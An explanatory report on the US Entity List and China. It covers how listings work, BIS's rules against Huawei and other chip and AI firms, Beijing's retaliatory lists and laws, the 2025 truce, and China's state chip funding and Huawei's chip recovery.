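# How China's government and firms have responded to the US Entity List, and how they judge it

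## What does an Entity List designation do, and which Chinese firms has it hit?

The Entity List is a US government register of foreign companies, research institutes, public bodies and individuals that may not receive American-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs the list. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds for inclusion have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. By July 2024 the list included about 715 entities from the People's Republic of China. The best known is Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, which BIS added in May 2019.

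China's government has since responded by creating its own lists and laws, funding domestic chipmaking and negotiating over the American rules. Many Chinese officials and executives also argue that the listings sped up the country's effort to replace American suppliers. To judge that claim, one needs to know fairly precisely what a listing does. It is in some respects much milder than the word "blacklist" suggests, though Huawei's became considerably harsher than originally designed.

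### How a listing works

An interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024), any member department can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding a name takes a simple majority, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president.

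The standard of evidence is not especially high. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* (2024), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an entity has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Producing weapons can qualify, as can obstructing American officials checking where exported goods ended up. Human rights count as a foreign policy interest. The committee can list an entity without a conviction, and the conduct need not involve American goods.

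Once BIS has published an entity's name, anyone in any country who wants to send it an item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules) must check its entry and, in most cases, apply for a licence. The phrase covers all US-origin items wherever they are, foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and some goods made abroad with American technology. The duty applies whether the listed firm is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, and most of the usual licence exceptions are unavailable. For some entities the requirement covers only certain categories of goods, but for Huawei it covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary items that would otherwise need no licence.

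Each entry also has its own policy for reviewing license applications. The most common is a presumption of denial, which means that officials will reject an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Other entries allow case-by-case review for at least some goods.

A listed firm can ask to be removed by writing to the committee's chair, in English, with reasons and supporting documents. BIS may remove the firm if the conduct has stopped and is unlikely to resume. Removal requires unanimous agreement, so one objecting department can keep a firm on the list unless the others escalate the dispute. The firm has no administrative appeal against a refusal, and the restrictions apply until BIS publishes the removal.

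Many dealings with a listed firm remain legal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed firm, and BIS has no jurisdiction over imports. Bank transfers are lawful unless they finance an unlawful shipment. An American company may do fundamental research with a listed Chinese university if nobody restricts publication of the results. The restrictions do not apply to legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS has listed them too, though the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, now suspended, would extend them to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed parties. However, BIS treats any dealing with a listed entity as a "red flag" that calls for extra checks, which gives cautious companies a reason to avoid even lawful trade.

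An Entity List designation restricts exports to the listed firm but not imports from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) confirmed that the listing did not stop Americans from importing Huawei handsets and paying for them. Sending a broken handset back to Huawei for repair required a licence, because that is an export.

### Huawei and the foundry route

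The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on 16 May 2019. As grounds, its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a 13-count federal indictment, which alleged among other things that Huawei had caused the export of American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence, and had obstructed the US Treasury's enforcement of its sanctions. BIS included the affiliates, which were spread over 26 countries and territories, because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions. One of them was HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm. BIS added another 46 affiliates in August 2019.

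The listing cut Huawei off from American components, software and technical support, and any licence application faced a presumption of denial. A temporary general licence let suppliers keep existing networks running and update phones already in use, largely for the benefit of Huawei's customers, including some rural carriers in the United States.

After the listing, Huawei could still get the chips it designed for itself. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed them, and foundries (factories that make chips for other companies), mainly TSMC in Taiwan, made them. The engineers used American design software and the factory used American machines, but the finished chips were Taiwanese products with little American content. The rules therefore did not cover them, and TSMC could ship them to Huawei without US government permission.

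BIS closed this route in two steps, both through the foreign direct product rule, which extends licence requirements to some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. It published the first change as the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), effective 15 May 2020. The change had two parts:

- If Huawei or a listed affiliate used specified American technology or software to produce a chip design, the design itself came under US export rules.
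- If a foreign foundry made a chip from Huawei's software or technology, and equipment essential to making it was itself the product of specified American technology, the finished chip came under the rules as well.

The second part was the one that mattered for TSMC. BIS defined essential equipment broadly enough to include testing machines, so a foundry could not avoid the rule by replacing one or two American tools. Chips already in production on 15 May could still go to Huawei without a licence until 14 September 2020.

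The May rule left a gap because it depended on who had designed the chip. Huawei could stop designing its own chips and buy standard ones from another non-American company, made on the same machines in the same factory. Some companies and associations pointed this out in their comments on the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), effective 17 August, dropped the design test. The rule now applied to a covered foreign-made item "no matter from whose design", if the supplier knew that the item would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the deal. The same notice added 38 affiliates, many of them cloud-computing units, which brought the number of listed Huawei entities to 153. It also ended the temporary licence, apart from a narrow permanent allowance for cybersecurity work.

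The comments that BIS rejected also shed light on its aims. An industry association asked for an exemption for older chips, such as radio components made with technology that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused, saying it wanted to review every transaction. Another commenter argued that if the goal was to stop Huawei from designing its own semiconductors, the US should let American firms sell the company ordinary substitutes. BIS would not promise that either. It did agree to consider licences case by case for foreign-made items useful only for equipment below the 5G level, which left some room for sales of 4G parts.

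In about fifteen months, the measure had grown from a ban on American goods into something close to a ban on buying advanced chips from anyone who used American tools, which included nearly every advanced foundry in the world. Huawei later recovered by using Chinese factories, but the legal pressure continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using them would also be a violation.

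BIS has since written versions of the foreign direct product rule for other listed firms, so the restrictions on two listed Chinese companies can be quite different. Footnotes on the list show which version applies to each firm. Footnote 1 marks the Huawei entities, footnote 4 marks firms tied to supercomputing and advanced chips, and footnote 5 marks a group of chipmaking entities for which even foreign-made production equipment may need a licence.

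### The other AI and chip firms

The US first put a large group of AI companies on the Entity List in October 2019, on human rights grounds unrelated to chips. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), named 28 entities, 20 of them police bodies in Xinjiang, the western Chinese region that is home to the Uyghurs. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, and the image-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. BIS held that the listed entities had a part in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

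SMIC, China's largest foundry, followed in December 2020. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) attributes the listing to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian technology to military use, and to evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military-industrial companies. SMIC's terms were much looser than Huawei's. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explained, the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, the most advanced generations, and BIS would review everything else case by case. Many machines can make both old and new generations of chip, so they were not "uniquely required" for advanced ones. The Congressional Research Service dates BIS's controls on such "node-agnostic" tools to 2024, a four-year gap that matters in explaining how SMIC came to make advanced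 chips while on the list.

BIS added YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, to the list in December 2022, citing a risk that the company would pass American items on to Huawei and Hikvision. In October 2023 it added designers of AI processors, including Biren and Moore Threads.

The biggest batch came in December 2024, when BIS listed 140 Chinese entities, by the Congressional Research Service's count. They included toolmakers, chip factories and investment firms. BIS said they helped China produce advanced chips, which it tied to military modernisation. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, saying its AI research also served military modernisation.

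BIS added another 42 Chinese entities in March 2025, including subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, which it linked to supercomputing for the military. It had listed the parent group two years earlier, but a listing does not cover separate subsidiaries, so the Inspur units could keep buying in the meantime, subject to the other export rules. Huawei used this limit in a different way, by selling its Honor phone business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

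In September 2025 BIS added 23 more Chinese entities, some for supplying controlled chipmaking equipment to SMIC. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration was holding back further listings that an interagency panel had already approved.

The stated reasons for listing changed over these six years. The US listed Huawei for allegedly breaking sanctions and the surveillance firms over human rights. By December 2024, helping China make advanced chips was nearly sufficient grounds by itself, and the military link was based more on the technology than on any particular deal. A firm accused of specific conduct can try to change it and ask for removal, but it is hard to see what a maker of chipmaking tools could offer short of leaving the business.

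### Three measures that are not the Entity List

Press reports and officials on both sides often run the Entity List together with other American measures that have different targets and different effects.

| Measure | Who runs it | Whom it targets | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Named foreign parties | Shipments to them of items under US export rules |
| Chip controls of October 2022, since tightened | BIS | Buyers across China | Advanced AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips |
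| Chinese military companies list | Defense Department | Named Chinese companies | Chiefly the Pentagon's own contracts with them |
| Uyghur forced-labour list | Task force under the Department of Homeland Security | Named producers and suppliers | Imports of their goods into the United States |

The country-wide chip controls are the easiest to confuse with the Entity List, because BIS runs both and a single firm can face both. The chip controls depend on the product and its destination, so they can affect a Chinese company that isn't listed. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors in October 2022, Nvidia built slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that was not on the Entity List, used the H800 for its language model. In August 2025, Washington approved sales of another reduced Nvidia chip, the H20. This also changed the country-wide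 controls, and no company left the Entity List because of it.

The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of September 2025, the memory maker CXMT was not on the Entity List, could still buy American chipmaking equipment, and had reportedly recalculated the features of its chips to stay below the limits in the October 2022 country-wide controls. Huawei and SMIC are subject to both the list and the country-wide controls, so it is hard to attribute what they did after 2022 to the listings alone.

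The forced-labour list limits what a producer can sell to Americans, whereas the Commerce Department's list limits what a listed firm such as Hikvision can buy. US customs officers presume that goods from a producer on the forced-labour list involve forced labour and keep them out unless the importer can prove otherwise. The two lists are easy to confuse because the forced-labour list's official title also contains the words "Entity List" and the Commerce Department's October 2019 listings also concerned Xinjiang.

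Inclusion on the Pentagon's list does not by itself create an export licence requirement. The June 2026 version named Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, BYD, DJI and Baidu (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). Within two weeks, on 22 June, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) banned exports of Chinese dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A ministry spokesperson described the ban as a response to the new names on the military list (Xinhua, 2026, *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*), so it does not count as Chinese retaliation for the Entity List.

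## How has Beijing retaliated through its own lists and laws?

China's most direct counterpart to the Entity List is the Unreliable Entity List, which names foreign companies, organisations and individuals that the government may bar from trading with China or investing there. MOFCOM announced it on 31 May 2019, fifteen days after BIS listed Huawei, and issued its rules on 19 September 2020. Beijing has since added several other lists and laws. On paper, these measures could make it very costly for a foreign company to stop supplying a listed Chinese firm, but China has used the Unreliable Entity List mostly against American arms makers, over Taiwan. It is hard to find a company that China punished simply for obeying the US Entity List.

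### The rules of the Unreliable Entity List

Under Article 2 of MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), China can act against a foreign party on either of two grounds:

- The party endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests.
- The party suspends normal transactions with a Chinese company, organisation or individual, or discriminates against one, in breach of "normal market transaction principles" and with serious damage as a result.

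The first ground is broad enough to cover almost any conduct, and the second covers a supplier that drops a Chinese customer because of a US listing.

A committee of government departments, with its office in MOFCOM, decides who goes on the list. It can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, and the foreign party may then defend itself. The committee weighs the danger to China, the damage to Chinese parties, whether the conduct complied with internationally accepted trade rules, and any other factors it thinks relevant. But Article 8 lets it skip the investigation if the facts are clear, so a company can be listed without a hearing.

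Under Article 10, the committee can restrict or ban a listed party's trade with China and its investment there, keep its staff out of the country, cancel their work and residence permits, impose fines, and take "other necessary measures". The committee can therefore stop a listed party from selling to China as well as buying from it, which the American list does not allow.

The committee may also set a deadline for the foreign party to change its conduct, and no measures apply until the deadline passes. If the party corrects its conduct in time and undoes the effects, the committee must remove it from the list. In other cases, a listed party can apply for removal, but the committee decides whether to remove it. A Chinese company that needs to trade with a listed party can ask for an exemption.

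MOFCOM denied that the rules were a response to US action against Huawei, WeChat and TikTok. When reporters asked about this the day after the rules came out, the head of the ministry's treaty and law department replied that publication was "a normal step in our legislative work" and that the list targeted no particular country (MOFCOM 2020).

The dates make the denial hard to accept. The same official traced the project back to May 2019, when MOFCOM announced the list. The US had listed Huawei that same month, which is probably not a coincidence. MOFCOM described the targets as foreign firms that cut off supplies to Chinese companies for non-commercial reasons, as American suppliers had just started doing to Huawei. In early June, Chinese officials reportedly met Microsoft, Dell, Samsung and SK Hynix, among others, and warned that companies joining in US sanctions could end up on the list.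 The final rules appeared five days after the deadline for foundries to ship Huawei the chips they already had in production, though that may be a coincidence.

### What the later tools add

MOFCOM issued its blocking rules in January 2021. They let it forbid compliance with a particular foreign law. If someone complies anyway, a Chinese party that loses money as a result can sue for damages. MOFCOM issued its first such order only on 2 May 2026, in response to US Treasury sanctions on five Chinese petrochemical companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that MOFCOM objected that the sanctions interfered with the companies' trade with third countries. The 2021 rules mainly address this kind of interference, so they are poorly suited to sales made directly from the United States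 to China.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 gave countermeasures a basis in national law. It allows the government to freeze the assets of people and organisations that help make or carry out foreign sanctions on China, refuse them visas and ban dealings with them. It also lets Chinese parties sue anyone who carries out such sanctions against them. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), cites a 2024 claim at the Nanjing Maritime Court that ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan, or about $14 million. Implementing rules of March 2025 also allow the government to seize intellectual property, ban data transfers and stop people from leaving the country.

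Two State Council decrees followed in April 2026. Decree 834, on supply chains, lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions, even if they have only threatened to cause harm. In June, MOFCOM issued procedures for Chinese companies to request an investigation, according to CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026).

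Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice declare a foreign measure improper, after which nobody may carry it out. The decree also created a "malicious entity list", separate from the Unreliable Entity List, for foreigners who promote or take part in such measures. Morrison Foerster's *China Issues New Regulations Countering Foreign States' Extraterritorial Restrictive Measures* suggests that the list could include lobbyists and think tanks. Reed Smith noted that the penalties can extend to any organisation that a listed party controls or helped to set up or run, with no minimum shareholding.

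MOFCOM's export control list is the closest of these tools in design to the US Entity List. Chinese exporters may not send dual-use items to a listed foreign party. People and companies abroad may not transfer dual-use items of Chinese origin to that party either, much as US rules apply to US goods anywhere in the world. MOFCOM can grant exceptions.

### An example: a supplier that stops selling to Huawei

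If an American company with a subsidiary in China stops selling radio chips to Huawei because BIS has refused it a licence, each of the Chinese tools could apply in a different way.

| Tool | What the authorities would have to do | What the supplier could face |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | Find that it broke off normal transactions and caused serious damage | A ban on trade with all of China and on investment there, plus fines and entry bans |
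| Blocking rules | Forbid compliance with the US restriction | A claim for damages from Huawei |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | For countermeasures, put the supplier on a sanctions list; Huawei could sue by itself | Frozen or seized property, a ban on dealings, a court claim |
| Decree 834 | Investigate the interruption of supply | Limits on trade and investment, travel bans |
| Decree 835 | Declare the US restriction improper | An order to stop complying, a place on the malicious entity list, a court claim |
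| Export control list | Cite national security and interests | Loss of Chinese dual-use materials |

The supplier could not satisfy both governments, because resuming shipments without a licence would break American law. In special circumstances, Decree 835 lets a Chinese citizen or organisation apply for permission to comply with a foreign measure, which might help the subsidiary but not its American parent. The supplier could ignore a Chinese court fairly safely if it had no property or business in China, but not if it had a large factory there.

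The law firm Morgan Lewis described cutting off a Chinese supplier or customer to comply with foreign export controls as the "highest-risk activity" under the new framework. Law firms have an interest in stressing such risks, so the record of whom China has actually punished is a useful check on that assessment.

### Whom China has listed

MOFCOM made no designations under the Unreliable Entity List until February 2023, when it named Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense. It added three more companies in 2024 and then, by Morgan Lewis's count, 67 in 2025. That made 72 in total by October 2025. Sorted by the grounds MOFCOM gave, they fall out as follows:

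| Stated ground | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to Taiwan or military cooperation with it | 56 | Lockheed Martin, Boeing Defense, Skydio |
| Breaking off transactions with Chinese firms or discriminating against them | 2 | Illumina, PVH |
| Mixed grounds, in the batch of 9 October 2025 | 14 | TechInsights, Dedrone by Axon, the Halifax International Security Forum |

Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, went on the list on 4 February 2025, the day new US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. MOFCOM had been investigating PVH since September 2024 for allegedly boycotting cotton and other products from Xinjiang, which makes PVH the one clear Xinjiang case. PVH could plausibly have argued that it was obeying the US ban on imports made with forced labour, which is separate from the Entity List. MOFCOM accused Illumina of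 the same general offence without saying which transactions it meant.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to work out who made them and how, had published findings on Huawei's chips. MOFCOM barred it from trade with China and new investment there. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reported that MOFCOM also told organisations and individuals in China not to give it data. MOFCOM's reasons for listing the whole batch were military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile remarks about China, and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. The last reason seems to fit TechInsights best. This is probably the listing most closely connected to the chip dispute, but TechInsights' offence was providing information rather than cutting off a Chinese customer.

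Going by its stated reasons, MOFCOM punished none of the 72 for obeying the Entity List, with the possible exception of Illumina, because the accusation against it was so vague. The 72 do not include TSMC, which stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, or the big American chipmakers that lost Huawei as a customer.

The most likely explanation is that China still needed those suppliers. A trade ban on a large chipmaker would have hurt all the other Chinese companies that bought from it, whereas the American arms makers had little business in China to lose. The threat of listing may still have had some effect, for instance by encouraging suppliers to apply for licences or to keep selling whatever remained legal, but public designations are not enough to establish whether it did.

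The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has a similar record. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners wrote in 2025 that enforcement had concentrated on foreign interference in Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet.

Many of the newer export control listings have no direct connection with the United States. MOFCOM added 20 Japanese entities in February 2026 for helping to strengthen Japan's military, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026), and another 20 in June. In July it added 14 from the European Union, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall.

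### The Affiliates Rule and the truce

China's lists mattered more as concessions to offer in negotiations. The main bargain concerned the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to firms at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS put the rule into effect on 29 September 2025. Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* explains that the stakes of several listed parties could be added together to reach 50%. Exporters would therefore have to investigate who owned their customers.

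China responded on 9 October, the day it listed TechInsights. Its most powerful measure was much wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chips and weapons. China dominates the world supply of these metals. The controls covered some foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese material. They also applied a 50% ownership test, copied fairly directly from the American rule, to subsidiaries of firms on China's export control list.

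The two governments reached a truce after talks in Kuala Lumpur later that month. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November 2025. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that BIS removed a Chinese subsidiary of the American distributor Arrow Electronics from the Entity List on the same day. China suspended for a year its October rare-earth controls and its measures against 11 American companies it had put on the Unreliable Entity List in April 2025. It ended the measures against ten others, having ended those against six in August.

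By mid-November 2025 China had lifted or suspended its measures against 27 of the 72 listed parties. MOFCOM had listed all 27 over Taiwan, in batches that coincided with new American tariffs. Its willingness to ease the measures as part of a trade deal suggests Taiwan was not the only reason for listing them.

The truce was due to expire in November 2026. An eighth round of trade talks, held in New York and Washington that September, produced matching extensions of two months:

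- BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- China continued to suspend its measures against the 11 companies on the Unreliable Entity List, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).
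- China did the same for 16 American entities on its export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

China's suspension has, in effect, replaced a ban with case-by-case review. Chinese companies must still apply for permission to deal with the 11, and exporters must apply for licences to send dual-use items to the 16.

### Did retaliation hold back new listings?

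The US stopped adding entities to its list at about the time of the truce. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS added 82 entities of all nationalities in March 2025, 32 in September, 29 in October and none in the first half of 2026. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, and that the latest gap, which had reached eight months by late June 2026, was the longest since 2008.

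Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published in June 2026, reported that more than 100 Entity List additions had been approved but not published, citing people familiar with the matter. They included DeepSeek and CXMT, whose listings the interagency committee had approved in 2025. One source said that at least 75 of the Chinese candidates worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland.

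Reuters' sources also said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the dates well and is the best evidence that fear of retaliation held back new listings.

It is less clear that China's own lists caused the pause. MOFCOM had been using the Unreliable Entity List since February 2023, yet BIS still made some of its largest Entity List additions after that, including 140 Chinese entities in December 2024. Then, in October 2025, China threatened the supply of rare earths to American manufacturers. That threat seems a much better explanation for the pause than sanctions on drone makers with few Chinese customers. BIS was also slow in other areas, which suggests that fear of Beijing was not the only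 cause. Reuters noted that it had promised in early 2025 to replace a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports and still hadn't done so.

The truce did not stop other American agencies either. The Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and China responded on 22 June with export bans on ten American entities. On the same day, China's Ministry of Finance barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies, though it exempted American-owned firms established in China. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, judged the response "largely symbolic". Most of the 46 were defence contractors that had never had a realistic chance of selling to the Chinese government, and the rare-earth producers among the ten were already unlikely to get Chinese materials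 or technology. Geopolitechs had put the chance of any retaliation at only about 30%, because China had done nothing visible when the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL the year before. Beijing seems to have wanted to discourage further listings without endangering the truce.

In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, but not DeepSeek, CXMT and the other Chinese firms the committee had approved for listing. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reported that BIS cited a risk that the seven companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. BIS was evidently still willing to act against suspected diversion by companies outside China. Its restraint towards Chinese firms looks real but amounts to a delay, because Washington can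 publish the approved listings without any further concession from Beijing.

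## How have the state and Huawei replaced what the listings cut off?

Retaliation could discourage new listings but not replace what the existing ones had cut off. Huawei needed someone to make its chips, and the Chinese factories that might do so needed machines and design software that came largely from the United States and its allies. The state mainly put money into those factories and their suppliers, while Huawei redesigned its products around what the factories could make. By 2026 Huawei was again designing and selling its own phone and AI chips, but it could not get enough of them made.

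### State money

The main state investor is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which has raised money in three phases to buy stakes in chip companies. *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (The Star, 2024) gives the amounts raised in the first two phases.

| Phase | Set up | Capital | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip factories, with stakes across the rest of the industry |
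| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Factories, memory and the supply chain |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Advanced packaging, equipment and materials, AI chips |

The first phase of China's Big Fund predates Huawei's listing by five years, so the listing cannot explain why China began funding a domestic chip industry. According to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), that phase backed SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, the toolmaker NAURA and Empyrean, which writes chip-design software. SMIC, the foundry that later revived Huawei's phone chips, therefore had state backing well before Huawei needed it. The second phase made its largest investment, about $1.5 billion, in SMIC.

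Big Fund III, at about $47.5 billion, is slightly larger than the first two funds combined. TechNode (2024) listed 19 shareholders, led by the Ministry of Finance with 17.4% and an arm of the China Development Bank with 10.5%. MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024) reports that six large state banks pledged 114 billion yuan, about a third of the total.

The new phase has moved away from ordinary chip factories. It invests partly through specialised sub-funds:

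- Huaxin Dingxin covers packaging and reusable chip designs. By August 2026 it had disclosed two deals, one of them 300 million yuan for 31.58% of Tiansui Xinyuan, which owns designs for image-processing circuits.
- Guotou Jixin covers equipment and materials and has been the most active. It put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, a maker of machines for stacking and bonding chips.
- Another arm backs AI computing, including YunSilicon, which makes networking chips, and TsingMicro, whose processors do some of their calculations inside memory.

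These sums are tiny beside 344 billion yuan, and a much larger one went to AI in general. Big Fund III supplied 60 billion yuan, about a sixth of its capital, to a new National Artificial Intelligence Fund, zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese business site TMTPost. In May, Fortune (2026) named the Big Fund as lead investor in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Some of the money raised for chips has thus gone to companies that use chips.

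The Big Fund's older phases have begun to sell some of their stakes. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported a series of sales from early 2026, including part of a stake in the chip designer Anlogic. Investors expect the third phase to be more cautious after corruption cases brought down several of the fund's executives, according to *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, a briefing on Chinese policy. They also expect it to concentrate on materials, equipment and other areas where China still depends on foreign suppliers.

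Besides spending money, the state has given chipmakers direct instructions. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The rule was unpublished, and officials relaxed it for advanced production lines where Chinese machines were not yet good enough. The government has also directed SMIC to license its two best manufacturing processes to its rival Hua Hong, according to a study for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). SMIC presumably would not have chosen to help a competitor, but the transfer makes China less dependent on SMIC's factories.

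### Huawei's statements from 2019 to 2025

He Tingbo, the head of HiSilicon, wrote to her staff on 17 May 2019, the day after the listing. She said that Huawei had spent years preparing for the loss of American chips and technology, and that its back-up chips would now go into use. In future, every new product would need a plan for self-reliance from the start.

She was right about the designs, but Huawei had no back-up factory. Ahmad and Wagner write that Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and, along with Apple, among the first to use its 5-nanometre process. Once BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, HiSilicon had good designs that no advanced foundry could make without a licence.

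Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, said at an industry conference in Shenzhen on 7 August 2020 that production of high-end Kirin phone chips would end on 15 September. He regretted that Huawei had gone into chip design but not manufacturing. Huawei then turned to Qualcomm, an American company, for its flagship phone processors, but US controls limited Huawei to 4G versions.

In February 2023 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told an audience of Chinese academics that in three years the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards. These are Huawei's own figures, and the component count gives a cheap capacitor the same weight as a processor. Huawei's flagship phones still used Qualcomm processors at the time.

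Better evidence came that August, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC made the phone's Kirin 9000S processor on N+2, a 7-nanometre-class process. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 of 2020 on a 5-nanometre process, so Huawei had regained its own phone chips by going back a manufacturing generation. Huawei also used N+2 for its next two flagship chips.

In October 2024, Ren was still telling organisers, coaches and students from an international programming contest that Huawei's survival was not yet certain. Schneider (2025) writes in a note in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* that Huawei's Ascend AI chips were "almost certainly" TSMC products obtained under false pretences. If so, Ren had reason to be cautious, because Huawei's AI business still relied on the foreign foundry it had supposedly replaced.

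Schneider's note accompanies a translation of an interview with Ren that People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran on its front page on 10 June 2025. Ren said Huawei's single chips were "still one generation behind the US" and that the company made up the difference with mathematics and by linking many chips into clusters. Later in the interview, he said stacking and clustering gave results that matched the state of the art.

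Both statements could be true, since a large enough cluster of weaker chips can do the same work, though it uses more electricity and hardware. Schneider also pointed out that Huawei had an incentive to sound weak in 2025, because Washington might then see less harm in relaxing its controls.

Huawei's phone chips offer an indirect check on Ren's estimate for AI chips. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) identified SMIC's newer N+3 process in that chip and judged it close to 5-nanometre performance. Ahmad and Wagner measured the chip in more detail and found that N+3 packs in transistors only about as densely as TSMC's N6, an older 7-nanometre-class process, while Apple and Qualcomm were using N4 and N3P. The Kirin performed like Android flagships from three years earlier. An Apple low-power core scored 20% higher on integer tests than the Kirin's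 fastest core, using one watt compared with the Kirin's 4.5. Ren's estimate of one generation therefore seems to understate the gap, at least for phones.

### The Tau Scaling Law and LogicFolding

He Tingbo had stayed out of public view since 2019. On 25 May 2026, at an international conference for circuit engineers in Shanghai, she presented what Huawei (2026) calls the Tau Scaling Law.

In electronics, tau (τ) is a time constant, τ = RC, where R is resistance and C is capacitance, the charge needed to change a voltage by a given amount. A larger τ means a slower signal. In a plain wire, both R and C increase with length, so the delay grows roughly with the square of the length. Halving the wire's length therefore cuts the delay to about a quarter. Designers can speed up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, but these use power and take up space.

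Chipmakers traditionally shortened these delays by shrinking everything on the chip. Huawei cannot shrink its transistors as fast as its rivals, so He proposed reducing the delay directly, by improving transistors, shortening wires and moving data more efficiently within and between chips. Ahmad and Wagner note that other engineers call this approach system-technology co-optimisation. The "law" is more a design strategy than an observed regularity.

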